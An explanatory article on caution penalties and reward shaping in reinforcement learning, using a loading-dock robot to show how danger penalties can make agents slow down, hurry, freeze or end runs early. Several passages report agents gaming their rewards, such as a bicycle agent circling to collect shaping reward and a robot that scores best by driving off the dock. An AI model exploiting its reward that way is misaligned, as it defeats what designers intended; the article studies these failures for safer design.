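# Penalties that make AI agents slow down near irreversible harm

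## What is a caution penalty, and why might an agent need one?

A caution penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that lowers the agent's score more as it gets closer to harm it cannot undo. Engineers hope the penalty will make the agent move more slowly, commit to less at a time, or stop and ask a person. Most of the methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. They have different names in robotics, autonomous driving and research on the side effects of AI systems, and not all of them have the same effect.

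Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels across a raised loading dock to a van, and the shortest route runs close to the edge. At each step the robot is in a *state*, which consists of its position, speed and direction, and whether it holds a parcel. It takes an *action*, such as speeding up, braking or turning, which leads to a new state. Its *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and learning means changing that rule. After each step the robot receives a single number called the *reward*. It earns 10 for a delivery and loses 0.1 for every step on the way.

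Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value. With γ = 0.99, a delivery 100 steps off is worth about 3.7 of its 10 points now. The *value* of a state s under a policy is the discounted total the robot can expect from there on:

V(s) = expected r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

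The best policy is the one with the highest value. A caution penalty changes the rewards that go into this sum. In its simplest form the new reward is

r′ = r − λd

where d is the *danger signal*, a number for how close or how likely harm is, and λ is the *penalty weight*, which sets how much danger counts against the task. The robot's motors and maps stay as they were. Any extra caution comes from the fact that a different policy now scores best.

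### Unsafe, irrecoverable and irreversible states

A car driving towards a pedestrian may be so close and so fast that it will hit them even if it brakes at once. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, use this case to distinguish two kinds of bad state. A *safety violation* is a state that the engineer has listed as harmful, such as the collision. An *irrecoverable* state is not itself a violation, but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. They call a state *unsafe* if it is either. The engineer has to list only the violations, because identifying irrecoverable states requires knowing how the car moves.

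The same thing happens on the dock. Suppose the robot is heading straight for the edge with no room to turn, and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second. It needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, but only half a metre from 1 metre per second. At 1.5 metres from the edge, the robot can still stop if it is moving at the slower speed, but not at the faster one. A map of the floor can't show which states are irrecoverable, because that depends on speed as well as position.

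The decisive error can therefore come well before the harm. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes a chain of states in which every available action leads one step closer to disaster. The mistake is the action that enters the chain, although it becomes visible only at the last step. Other harms can still be prevented just before they happen. *Trial without Error* (2017), a study of human oversight of agents that play Atari games, calls such catastrophes "locally avoidable". In Pong, for example, the paddle can move up at the last moment before it enters a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. A penalty that starts at the last moment could work in Pong but would come too late for the car.

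A state is *irreversible* if the agent cannot return to its earlier condition, or can do so only with great difficulty. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, give the example of a robot arm that has pushed an object off a table and needs outside help to continue. A delivery robot that has fallen off a loading dock also needs help, but a worker with a forklift could lift it back in ten minutes. Whether the fall is irreversible therefore depends on whether we count only the robot's abilities or the worker's as well. Irreversible changes are also not necessarily bad, since handing over a parcel is hard to undo but is the purpose of the delivery robot's trip.

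Irreversibility is also different from difficulty. The benchmark *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) pairs tasks that have identical layouts, rewards and penalties but differ in reversibility. In one version of a simple navigation task, a drain pulls harder than the agent can push. In the other, the drain pulls with 80% of the agent's maximum force, so the agent can steer back out. A difference in performance between the two versions then comes from the trap being permanent.

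### Reversibility is a matter of degree

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that the irreversibility of a change is proportional to the time and energy needed to undo it. In their example, taking the lid off a glass jar is easy to undo, but smashing the jar is not. The limiting case is a state from which the agent can never act again.

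*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) makes this exact by calling an action reversible within a budget *k*. Its example is a shopping agent for which every action costs 1, except returning an item, which costs 10. Removing an item from the cart costs 1. Undoing an order means getting back to a full cart, which costs 3 before the item ships (cancel, search, add) and 12 afterwards, because the agent can no longer cancel and must return the item. The item may also sell out while the agent tries to add it again, and the agent may have to repeat the search any number of times. The 12 is therefore only the minimum cost of undoing a shipped order. The worst-case cost, which is the better guide for safety, has no upper limit.

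The definition can also include a time limit. *Learning to Undo* (2025) scores each action from 0 to 1 by how often the agent returns to its earlier state within K steps. The score is easy to collect, but an agent that could go back and never has reason to will get the same low score as one that is stuck.

Physical effort is often a minor part of what makes a software agent's actions hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, authority to write it back without someone else's help, and no outsider who has already seen or acted on the change. A public message fails the third condition even after it is deleted. Compensation, such as a refund, is a weaker remedy and may arrive long after the harm. *Revisable by Design* (2026) puts it in a separate class, between actions with an exact inverse and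 actions with no remedy. People also find these classes hard to apply. When Sufi used AI assistance to review 148 draft ratings of software tools, his rating matched the draft for 75 of them and was higher for 67. These figures do not measure accuracy, because Sufi was the only reviewer and a coauthor, but he and Waghmare attribute some of the differences to unstated assumptions about who is watching and who can restore the earlier state.

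### When harm counts as a catastrophe

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) define a "catastrophe" as any error that can't be repaired. For example, a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later. They point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that good performance later can offset any error. Without that assumption, an agent with no prior knowledge has no good way to decide whether to try a new action, because the action might lead to high or low reward forever, and the agent can only find out by taking it.

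A low average risk is not enough when a single failure is catastrophic. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) distinguishes its own results, in which the total chance of catastrophe goes to zero, from results in which only the average chance does. Suppose the robot's chance of falling is 1/2 on its first trip, 1/3 on its second, 1/4 on its third and so on. Over a thousand trips, the average risk is about 0.65% per trip and still shrinking, but the robot's chance of completing them all without a fall is 1 in 1,001.

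Irreparability alone makes a poor definition of catastrophe, however, since a broken vase would qualify. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, add a scale of severity. At one end is the *baseline value*, what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. At the other is the *orthogonal value*, the worth of a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want. Their illustration is a city built in the computer game Minecraft, with every block then replaced at random. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

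V ≤ V_baseline − η(V_baseline − V_orthogonal).

In the small grid example in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so at η = 0.5 any performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic. The broken vase falls below the baseline but counts only as detrimental. In an early version of the paper, they set the lower end of the scale at what a supremely competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, but they dropped this because it depended on non-obvious facts about what such an agent would do. The newer definition is a tool for theorists. It averages over everything the designer is unsure of, and nobody could compute it on a loading dock to use as a danger signal.

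### Where the penalty can go

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) collects examples of three kinds of penalty used in reward functions for self-driving cars. Many designs give a fixed penalty for a collision and none otherwise. A variant multiplies that penalty by 0.5 plus the square of the speed, which makes the penalty for a crash at 2 metres per second six times as large as for one at half a metre per second. Other designs penalize the car for being close to the nearest obstacle. A third group uses *time to collision*, the distance left divided by the closing speed, and increases the penalty as it shrinks below some threshold.

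For a robot 2 metres from the edge and pointing at it, simple versions of the three give these charges at each step:

| Penalty on | Formula | Parked | At 0.5 m/s | At 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entering the harmful state | a cost paid only on falling | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| being near it | λ ÷ distance | 0.5λ | 0.5λ | 0.5λ |
| moving fast near it | λ × speed ÷ distance | 0 | 0.25λ | λ |

A penalty for closeness is the same for a parked robot as for one at the same distance that barely has enough room to stop. Abouelazm and colleagues similarly report that time to collision is a better measure of risk on the road than distance, because a short time calls for an immediate response and a short distance may be harmless.

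### What slowing down can mean

For the dock robot, slowing down most obviously means moving at a lower speed. A shopping agent has no physical speed to reduce, but it can take smaller steps that commit it to less, such as filling the cart and leaving the order for later. An agent can also pause to gather information or ask a question, which is worthwhile only if it might learn something useful in the meantime.

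An agent can ask for help before harm occurs or after it. Plaut and colleagues design an agent that can consult a mentor at any step to see what the mentor would do, and it does so mainly in unfamiliar situations. Under their assumptions, it needs help less and less often, and the average gap between its performance and the mentor's goes to zero. The robots of Xie and colleagues learn to avoid irreversible states and call for help if they end up in one anyway. One kind of slowing down can't replace another, since a robot that moves slowly towards an edge will still fall if it never checks where it is.

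### Why add a penalty at all?

An agent with the right objective and sound beliefs would already be careful. If the dock robot faces a penalty of 1,000 for falling and knows exactly how well its brakes work, it needs no extra penalty for getting close to the edge. The penalty for falling also lowers the value of earlier states. At γ = 0.99, it lowers the value of a state ten steps before an unavoidable fall by about 904. The best policy therefore brakes in time, even if the robot has never fallen. Thomas and colleagues prove a version of this for worlds without chance, where a large enough penalty on the harmful states alone makes every optimal action safe.

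Real agents fall short of this in several ways, and a caution penalty compensates for what is missing. Sometimes the reward leaves out a term or sets it far too low. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway with staying parked. Of the nine published reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash the higher score. Even the strictest of the nine would have scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

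In other cases the reward is fine but the agent's model of the world is wrong. Thomas and colleagues note that prediction errors compound, because each predicted step builds on the last. A robot that has never driven on a wet floor may predict that it can stop in 2 metres when it needs 3. A penalty for speed near the edge leaves some margin for that error, even if the designers never considered wet floors. Agents that learn without a model are worse off, since they must encounter some harm before they learn to avoid it.

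An agent can also forget a danger it has learned about. Many agents learn from a limited store of recent experience, and as the robot gets better at staying on the dock, newer experience replaces the falls in that store. Without those examples, its estimate of the danger may drift until the robot falls again. A danger signal kept separate from the rest of its learning could prevent this.

Knox and colleagues would rather fix the objective. They tell designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". A penalty for falling measures an outcome, so they would accept it. Penalties for being near the edge, or for moving fast near it, are advice about how to avoid falling, and that advice can be wrong. One of the driving rewards they reviewed penalises lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. On the dock, a penalty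 for being near the edge might push the robot into the middle of the floor, where people walk. Knox and colleagues extend the warning to penalties on an agent's overall impact. A related objection is that somebody has to supply the danger signal, and an engineer who knows enough to write a good one could often put the same knowledge into the reward or the model.

This argument is convincing when the reward function is wrong. If it ranks crashing above staying parked, engineers can fix it by penalizing crashes more heavily. The argument is less convincing when the model is wrong, because engineers cannot correct errors nobody has found yet, and a margin for error often has little downside. Knox and colleagues leave some room for this, since they allow thoughtfully justified exceptions and temporary guidance that fades out as the agent learns.

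Fully repairing the objective may also be infeasible. Marklund and colleagues argue that for a sufficiently capable agent in a complex environment, almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads to catastrophe, because specifying a safe one would take an impractical amount of information. Their argument also applies to caution penalties, since a penalty written into such an objective is part of it. They propose limiting the agent's capabilities instead. A dock robot is far less capable than the agents they describe, so its engineers can reasonably make the objective reflect how bad a fall is and also add a margin for the model's errors.

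## Does a penalty near danger make an agent slow down or hurry?

A caution penalty can make the dock robot speed up. If the penalty grows with every second the robot spends near the edge, the robot can lower the total by getting past sooner. If the penalty grows with every metre instead, speed makes no difference to the total. The robot has a reason to slow down only when doubling its speed would more than double the penalty per second.

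### The price of one metre

Suppose the robot has to cross a stretch of floor near the edge, and every second of the trip costs it c. At speed v, one metre takes 1/v seconds. If a caution penalty adds p per second, that metre costs

(c + p) ÷ v

The robot's best speed minimizes this cost. The calculation leaves out discounting and assumes the robot can change speed instantly.

If the penalty is a flat φ per second, the robot loses (c + φ) ÷ v crossing the metre. This loss shrinks as v grows, so the robot drives as fast as its motor allows. It would do that without the penalty too, because it already loses c per second. The penalty changes the best speed only if moving fast also adds to the loss. Suppose c is 1 and the motor's energy use adds a loss of 0.04v² per second. The best speed is then √((1 + φ) ÷ 0.04). Setting φ to 3 to make the robot careful therefore doubles its best speed, from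 5 metres per second on safe floor to 10.

Raulin-Foissac and Nicolas (2026), in *Physics of anticipatory active matter, with application to crowd dynamics*, derive the same kind of formula for pedestrians. Their walkers incur a penalty of αv² per second for effort and Φ per second for everything unpleasant about where they are, including crowding and not having arrived yet. The best speed is √(Φ/α), so a walker should move fastest through the most unpleasant places. They remark that the best path is the one a particle would take if its neighbours attracted it, even though the walkers want to keep their distance.

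The simulated crowds still slow down because walkers block each other at close range. The formula covers only the coarse part of each walker's plan, beyond the next few seconds. In a simulated corridor, average speed fell as the crowd grew denser and reached zero at 2.2 people per square metre. Slow movement near obstacles is therefore weak evidence that a penalty is working, because the agent may have no room to move faster.

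A penalty proportional to speed, p = φv, adds φ to the cost of the metre at any speed. The motion planner in *CHOMP* (2013) works this way. Its objective, written out in *Log-GPIS-MOP* (2022), multiplies the cost of being near an obstacle by the robot's speed and adds half the speed squared to keep the motion smooth. *Motion planning in high-dimensional spaces* (2018) explains that a robot arm therefore accumulates the same obstacle cost however fast it moves. This is sensible for choosing the shape of a path, since the planner can't make a bad path look good by rushing through the bad part. But the obstacle cost gives the arm no reason to slow down beside a person. T-CHOMP, a variant from *Space-Time Functional Gradient Optimization for Motion Planning*, chooses the timing as well as the path, so engineers can use costs that depend on time.

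All of these penalties fit the form p = φ(x)vⁿ, where φ(x) is the danger signal at position x multiplied by the penalty weight. The metre then costs

c/v + φvⁿ⁻¹

With n = 0 the penalty is flat per second, and with n = 1 it is flat per metre. If n is below 1, both terms shrink as v grows and the robot hurries. If n is above 1, the first term shrinks and the second grows, so there is a best speed in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives

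v = (c ÷ ((n − 1)φ))^(1/n)

The robot slows down as danger increases. With n = 2, it halves its speed when φ quadruples. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues used this exponent on a quadrotor and a model car in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017), where the penalty for a predicted collision grew with the square of speed.

The time cost c matters as much as φ. An engineer who quadruples c to speed up deliveries will also double the robot's speed at the edge. If c is zero, the formula gives a speed of zero, and the robot never crosses.

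### A robot that slows as it nears the edge

Let n = 2, c = 1 and φ = 4/d², where d is now the distance to the edge in metres. The best speed is √(1/φ), or d/2. The robot drives at 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres from the edge and at 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre away.

At these speeds, the danger penalty is (4/d²) × (d/2)² = 1 per second at every distance, which equals the time penalty. As φ rises, the robot slows until the danger penalty is back at 1 per second, and it incurs that penalty for longer.

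Each metre adds 2 ÷ (d/2) = 4/d to the total of time and penalty. Adding this up from 10 metres to 1 metre gives 4 ln 10, or about 9.2. The trip takes 4.6 seconds, so half of the total is time and half is penalty. A robot moving at a constant 5 metres per second would take only 1.8 seconds but incur 18 in penalties, while at a constant half a metre per second it would take 18 seconds and incur 1.8. The total is 19.8 at either speed, more than twice the total for slowing down gradually.

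Every further tenfold cut in the distance to the edge adds 9.2 to the penalty, so the robot never reaches the edge. In this respect the penalty resembles a barrier function, which engineers use to keep a robot out of a region.

The example is unrealistic because real robots can't change speed instantly. With the brakes described earlier, the dock robot would need 12.5 metres to stop from 5 metres per second, and it has only 10. A robot that plans for its braking distance would have to start slowing earlier than the formula gives.

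Adding a second penalty can also undo much of the slowing. Suppose an engineer worries that the speed penalty is too weak and adds a penalty of 4/d² per second for being near the edge, regardless of speed, similar to the proximity penalties that Abouelazm and colleagues found in driving rewards. This acts like a larger time penalty, so the best speed rises to √(d²/4 + 1). At 1 metre from the edge, the robot drives at 1.1 metres per second instead of 0.5, and it never drops below 1 metre per second however close it gets.

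### When hurrying is the safer choice

Hurrying is sometimes right. Someone crossing a road is at risk for as long as they are on it, and walking slowly doesn't make the cars less dangerous. Suppose the road is 6 metres wide and there is a 1% chance each second that a car arrives and can't stop. Crossing at 1 metre per second carries a risk of about 6%, and crossing at 2 metres per second about 3%.

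Real harm follows the same rule as penalties. If the expected harm per second at speed v is h(v), then the expected harm per metre is h(v)/v. Slowing down therefore lowers the total expected harm over a given distance only if h(v) rises more than proportionally with v.

Expected harm depends on how often accidents happen and how bad they are. Suppose that someone steps in front of the dock robot once every 1,000 seconds on average, whatever its speed, and that the severity of the injury grows with the square of the speed. At half the speed, the trip takes twice as long, so there are twice as many accidents, but each does a quarter of the damage, which halves the total harm. If the robot is so heavy that any contact is fatal, halving its speed doubles the expected number of deaths.

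Driving off the edge does the same damage at any speed, but a slower robot is less likely to do it. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so at half the speed the robot can notice the edge from a quarter of the distance and still stop.

An engineer must therefore know how the harm depends on speed before choosing n. A penalty on speed squared suits a robot that might hit someone or fail to detect the edge of a dock, but it would also make a robot cross a road too slowly. A fixed penalty per second would get the robot off the road quickly, but it would also make it speed along the dock.

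### Detours and giving up

The robot can also take another route or stay where it is. It compares total costs, with time and penalties added together:

| Response | When it is best | Example on the dock |
|---|---|---|
| Hurry | the penalty per second rises more slowly than speed (n < 1) | a flat 3 per second raises the best speed from 5 to 10 m/s |
| Slow down | the penalty per second rises faster than speed (n > 1) | a penalty of 4v²/d² gives 5 m/s at 10 m and 0.5 m/s at 1 m |
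| Detour | another route costs less than the best crossing | a 40-metre ramp to the van costs 8 at 5 m/s, and the approach along the edge costs 9.2 |
| Give up | every route costs more than the reward plus the cost of idling | the van is 10 cm from the edge, so reaching it costs 18.4, while the parcel earns 10 and idling is free |

A robot can slow down and detour on the same trip. Suppose it has to travel between two points that are 10 metres apart and both 1 metre from the edge, with the penalty from the worked example. Driving straight along the edge at half a metre per second takes 20 seconds and scores 40, where lower is better. The best route is a 14-metre arc that swings out to 5.1 metres from the edge, which takes 9.3 seconds and scores 18.5. The longer route is quicker because the robot can drive faster away from the edge.

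People make similar choices. Raulin-Foissac and Nicolas compare their model with a field study at a light festival in Eindhoven, where visitors could go straight ahead or take a longer route around a large pillar. Nearly everyone went straight when few people were around, and a growing share took the longer route as the crowd thickened.

A detour can be dangerous if the engineer has missed a hazard along it. If forklifts use the ramp but the ramp has no penalty, the robot will treat it as safe. An engineer who looks only at the robot's distance from the edge would count the detour as a success.

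Whether the robot gives up depends on the penalty for doing nothing. If a delivery is worth 10 points and the approach carries a 9.2-point penalty, the robot gains 0.8. If it also has to come back and the penalty applies in both directions, the penalty totals 18.4 and the robot loses 8.4 points overall. A robot that can idle without penalty will refuse that job. But if it loses 1 point per second until it finishes or reaches a 30-second limit, it would lose 30 points by refusing, so it goes.

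### Simulated walkers that stopped moving

Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated pedestrians with penalties very close to those in the derivation. The reward subtracted e_s + e_w v² per second for the energy each walker used. With typical human values of e_s = 2.23 and e_w = 1.26, the formula gives a best speed of √(2.23/1.26), or 1.33 metres per second, close to normal walking speed. The aim was natural-looking movement, so e_w didn't rise near danger. The experiment can therefore show how trained agents respond to penalties on time and speed, but not how they respond to a danger signal.

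The five scenes each had 20 to 50 walkers and included a circle that everyone had to cross at once and a narrow gap in a wall. Walkers had 20 seconds to reach their goals. The researchers trained each reward function eight times in each scene and scored it by the energy the walkers used, plus an estimate of the energy they would still have needed to reach their goals.

When the reward contained the energy cost, a bonus for arriving and a penalty for collisions, the walkers learned to stand still in all five scenes. They scored between 451 and 463, where lower is better, while walkers trained with almost all the other reward functions scored between 58 and 130. The gap overstates the energy wasted, because standing still for 20 seconds uses only about 45, and the rest of the score is an estimate for the distance they never walked.

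Kwiatkowski and colleagues give three reasons why a walker may end up standing still. The first is the time limit. Walking at the best speed incurs a penalty of about 3.35 per metre, so if arriving earns nothing, walking to any goal more than 13.3 metres away is penalised more than standing for 20 seconds. The second is discounting. A slow walker incurs most of the extra penalty in later seconds, which count for less, and with a discount factor around 0.99 the best speed can be zero. The third is the learning process. Early in training, walkers rarely reach their goals, so they are penalised for moving and get no reward for it. The easiest way to improve is to move less, and they may never discover that arriving would have been better.

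A further experiment in the circle scene helps separate these explanations. The researchers taught walkers to reach their goals, then switched them to the pure energy cost. Walkers with a discount factor of 0.99 soon stopped moving, while those without discounting kept walking as well as before. The walkers that stopped already knew how to reach the goal, so discounting is a more likely cause of their failure than lack of skill. Under a caution penalty, a robot could likewise look careful because it has learned to put off penalties.

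Kwiatkowski and colleagues got the walkers moving again by adding a reward of 2√(e_s e_w) per metre of progress towards the goal. A walker heading straight for its goal at speed v then receives a total reward of −(√e_w v − √e_s)² per second. This is zero at 1.33 metres per second and negative at every other speed, so a walker moving at that speed has no net penalty to postpone.

One scene did involve a moving danger. Twenty walkers had to cross the path of a car-like obstacle to reach their goals. Walkers trained with a reward for progress and a penalty only for exceeding the comfortable speed learned to rush across in front of the car. Those trained with the same reward and the full energy penalty waited or set off behind it. The walkers that rushed scored 120, and the best group trained with the energy penalty scored 85.

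The two rewards differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show that squaring the speed caused the difference in scores. The best group's energy cost also covered acceleration, and without that term the score was 108. Training order also mattered. Walkers that started with the speeding penalty and later switched to the energy cost still scored 111, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues report that it was hard to move them from rushing to waiting. If the same is true of robots, a caution penalty added late in training may not easily slow a robot that has already learned to hurry.

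Slow movement can also be an unintended effect of the reward. One version of the reward gave walkers a final penalty for the distance they had left, calculated as if they would cover it at the ideal speed. These walkers approached their goals slowly because the penalty was so small that they had little reason to arrive.

### When ending the run is cheapest

An agent can also avoid further penalties by ending its run early. If harm ends the run, a per-step penalty can make harm the best option.

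The dock robot's original reward already has this problem. A delivery 100 steps away is worth about 3.7 now, but the penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to about 6.3 after discounting, so carrying on is worth −2.7. If falling off the dock ends the run with no penalty, a robot standing at the edge does better by driving off. Adding a caution penalty of 0.5 per step over the last 20 steps of the route lowers the value of carrying on to −6.8. A penalty of 5 for falling would have kept the robot on the dock under the original reward, but with the caution penalty the robot does better by falling.

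Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its world works. They define death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and takes no more actions, and show that for such an agent this is equivalent to receiving zero reward forever. If all rewards are zero or more, the agent avoids certain death as long as it has something better to do. If all rewards are negative, it takes the first chance to die. Subtracting a constant from every reward can switch the agent from the first behaviour to the second, although the same change would make no difference in problems without death. Martin and colleagues warn that nobody can build the agents they study and that real ones may behave differently, but the dock example needs only ordinary discounted rewards.

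Sometimes the problem is in the learning program. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, includes a world with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the run. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other. This world tests imitation learning, in which a program infers a reward from demonstrations. Many implementations wrongly assign zero value to the end of a run, so the agent tends to quit early if the learned rewards are negative and keep going if they are positive.

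An agent with a bias towards quitting does well in the −1 version, where quitting is correct, and badly in the +1 version. Testing only the first would make the bias look like skill. A test of a caution penalty can mislead in the same way if it counts only the seconds a robot spends near the edge. That number falls if the robot learns to keep its distance, but also if it races past, never leaves its parking spot or drives off the dock in the first second. To tell these cases apart, engineers also need to record the robot's speed at each distance, how many parcels it delivers and how each run ends.

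## What can reward shaping change in a cautious agent?

The penalties described so far change which policy scores best, and some of them make the robot hurry, freeze or fall. Engineers can avoid these side effects with a form of *reward shaping*, which means adding extra reward during training to help an agent learn while still judging it by the original reward. This form doesn't change which policy scores best, so it also can't make a fully trained agent any slower.

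Badly chosen extra reward can lead an agent to pursue that reward instead of the task it was meant to teach. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. According to Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, gaining reward on each lap.

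### Extra reward that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The engineer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*. Each time the agent moves from s to s′, it receives

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of its usual reward. If Φ is negative near harm, the agent loses reward when it approaches and gets it back when it leaves. Ng and colleagues proved that this leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever the potential. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environments, so an engineer who uses one needs to know more about the environment to rule that out.

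The proof consists of adding up the extra reward over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. With discounting, the first three steps contribute

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The potential of s₁ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does that of every later state except the last. Everything in between cancels, which leaves

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

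If the run never ends and the potential stays within fixed bounds, the first term shrinks to zero. The second depends only on the run's starting state, which the agent can't change. Every policy's value from a given state therefore shifts by the same amount. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, because the difference in value between any two policies is unchanged.

On the dock, let Φ be −4 on a strip of floor near the edge and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. Driving onto the strip gives the robot a shaping reward of −3.6, each further step there gives 0.4, and leaving gives 4. The 0.4 only makes up for the delay in receiving the 4. Suppose the robot enters, stays for three more steps and leaves. The rewards, discounted to the moment of entry, are −3.6, 0.36, 0.324, 0.292 and 2.624, which add up to zero. The total is also zero if the robot leaves at once or stays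 forever.

The potential can also depend on speed, since speed is part of the state. The robot would then lose reward for accelerating near the edge and get it back when it braked or drove away. These changes would still add up to zero, so the robot would lose nothing overall by speeding along the strip.

The factor γ in the formula is easy to forget, and leaving it out changes the objective:

| Extra reward | Entering the strip | Each further step there | Leaving | Total for 1 step on the strip | Total for 10 steps |
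|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | −3.6 | +0.4 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | −4 | 0 | +4 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| flat penalty of 0.4 per step | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | −2.6 |

Without γ, the totals equal those from a flat penalty per step, so the robot has a reason to hurry along the strip.

### When the run ends near the edge

If a run ends, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains and depends on the agent's final state. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. At γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards for the last step are 900 and 109, so the agent learns to choose the state whose original reward is 0.

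Grześ had earlier suggested giving no extra reward on the last step, but this only moves the problem to the states just before the end. His solution is to set the potential to zero wherever a run stops, including when time runs out. A state that ends one run can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it.

Under this rule, a robot that falls from the strip receives the same +4 as one that drives to safety, so the original reward must contain the whole deterrent against falling. An engineer who objects to the +4 after a fall might keep the potential at −4 there instead. That adds a penalty of 4γᴺ for falling at step N, which may be sensible, but the theorem no longer applies.

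### What changes during learning

Many agents learn by keeping an estimate, called a *Q-value*, of the total reward that will follow each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared an agent that receives the extra reward with one that instead starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values. Given the same experiences, both agents change their Q-values by the same amounts. They also choose actions with the same probabilities under the usual rules, which depend only on differences between Q-values in a state. In this setting, a danger score added as a potential acts as a first guess about how bad each state is, which the agent then corrects from experience.

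Good initial Q-values can prevent accidents during training. Suppose all of the robot's Q-values start at zero, except those on the strip, which start at −4. When the robot first drives onto the strip, it loses the usual 0.1 for the step and revises its estimate for that action towards −0.1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.7. The lower estimate discourages it from returning, although it has never fallen. If every Q-value started at zero, the robot would have to fall to learn of the danger, and a simple learner would then need further visits to lower its estimates for the earlier actions that lead to the edge.

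The caution fades if the strip turns out to be harmless. As the robot drives along it without falling, its real results replace the −4. With enough practice everywhere, the robot learns the same policy it would have learned without the danger score, including the same speed near the edge.

The potential is most useful when it is close to the true value of each state. Klassen notes that learning would be easy if the potential equalled each state's value under the best policy. A danger score should therefore be in the same units as the reward. If the penalty for a fall is 1,000, a score of −4 roughly suits a place where the robot has a 0.4% chance of falling.

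Poor starting values can slow learning. Wiewiora warns that an agent whose Q-values start too low may need a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem to reach its goal for the first time. In a deterministic world, if the values start high enough, the number of steps grows only polynomially. Danger scores lower the starting values by design, so a robot whose van is parked beside the strip might take a long time to discover that it can deliver there.

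### Caution that lasts

A penalty produces lasting caution only if later rewards don't cancel it out. A fully trained agent will then accept a lower task reward to avoid the penalty, for example by delivering later. The designer has to justify that loss, for instance by pointing to harm that the task reward leaves out or to likely errors in the agent's model of the world.

A penalty can be called reward shaping and still change the agent's objective. The paper that introduced *intrinsic fear*, a learned danger penalty, calls it reward shaping, but it changes the objective. An engineer can check a penalty by adding up the discounted extra reward over trips that start and end at the same safe spot. If the total depends on what the agent did along the way, the penalty changes the objective.

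In practice, training stops before an agent is optimal, so even a shaping potential can have lasting effects. A robot that rarely visits the strip may never correct its pessimistic first guess and so keep avoiding it. Early habits can also persist, as they did when Kwiatkowski and colleagues' simulated walkers first learned to rush in front of a car. But an engineer can't rely on caution that comes from incomplete training, because more training may remove it.

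In theory, adding a constant to the potential should make no difference to the best policy. But in a neural network experiment from Müller and Kudenko's *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adding one measurably improved learning. Bahrpeyma, who cites the experiment in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), points out that the theorem identifies the best policy but doesn't describe how a particular program learns.

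### Danger scores that change or depend on the action

A robot that learns its danger score will revise it during training. In 2012, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem to such changing potentials. If the score for the strip worsens from −4 to −10 while the robot is on it, the robot loses 3.6 on entering, loses 5 on the next step and gets 10 back on leaving. After discounting, these amounts are −3.6, −4.5 and 8.1, which again add up to zero. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, rely on this result to keep improving a potential throughout training.

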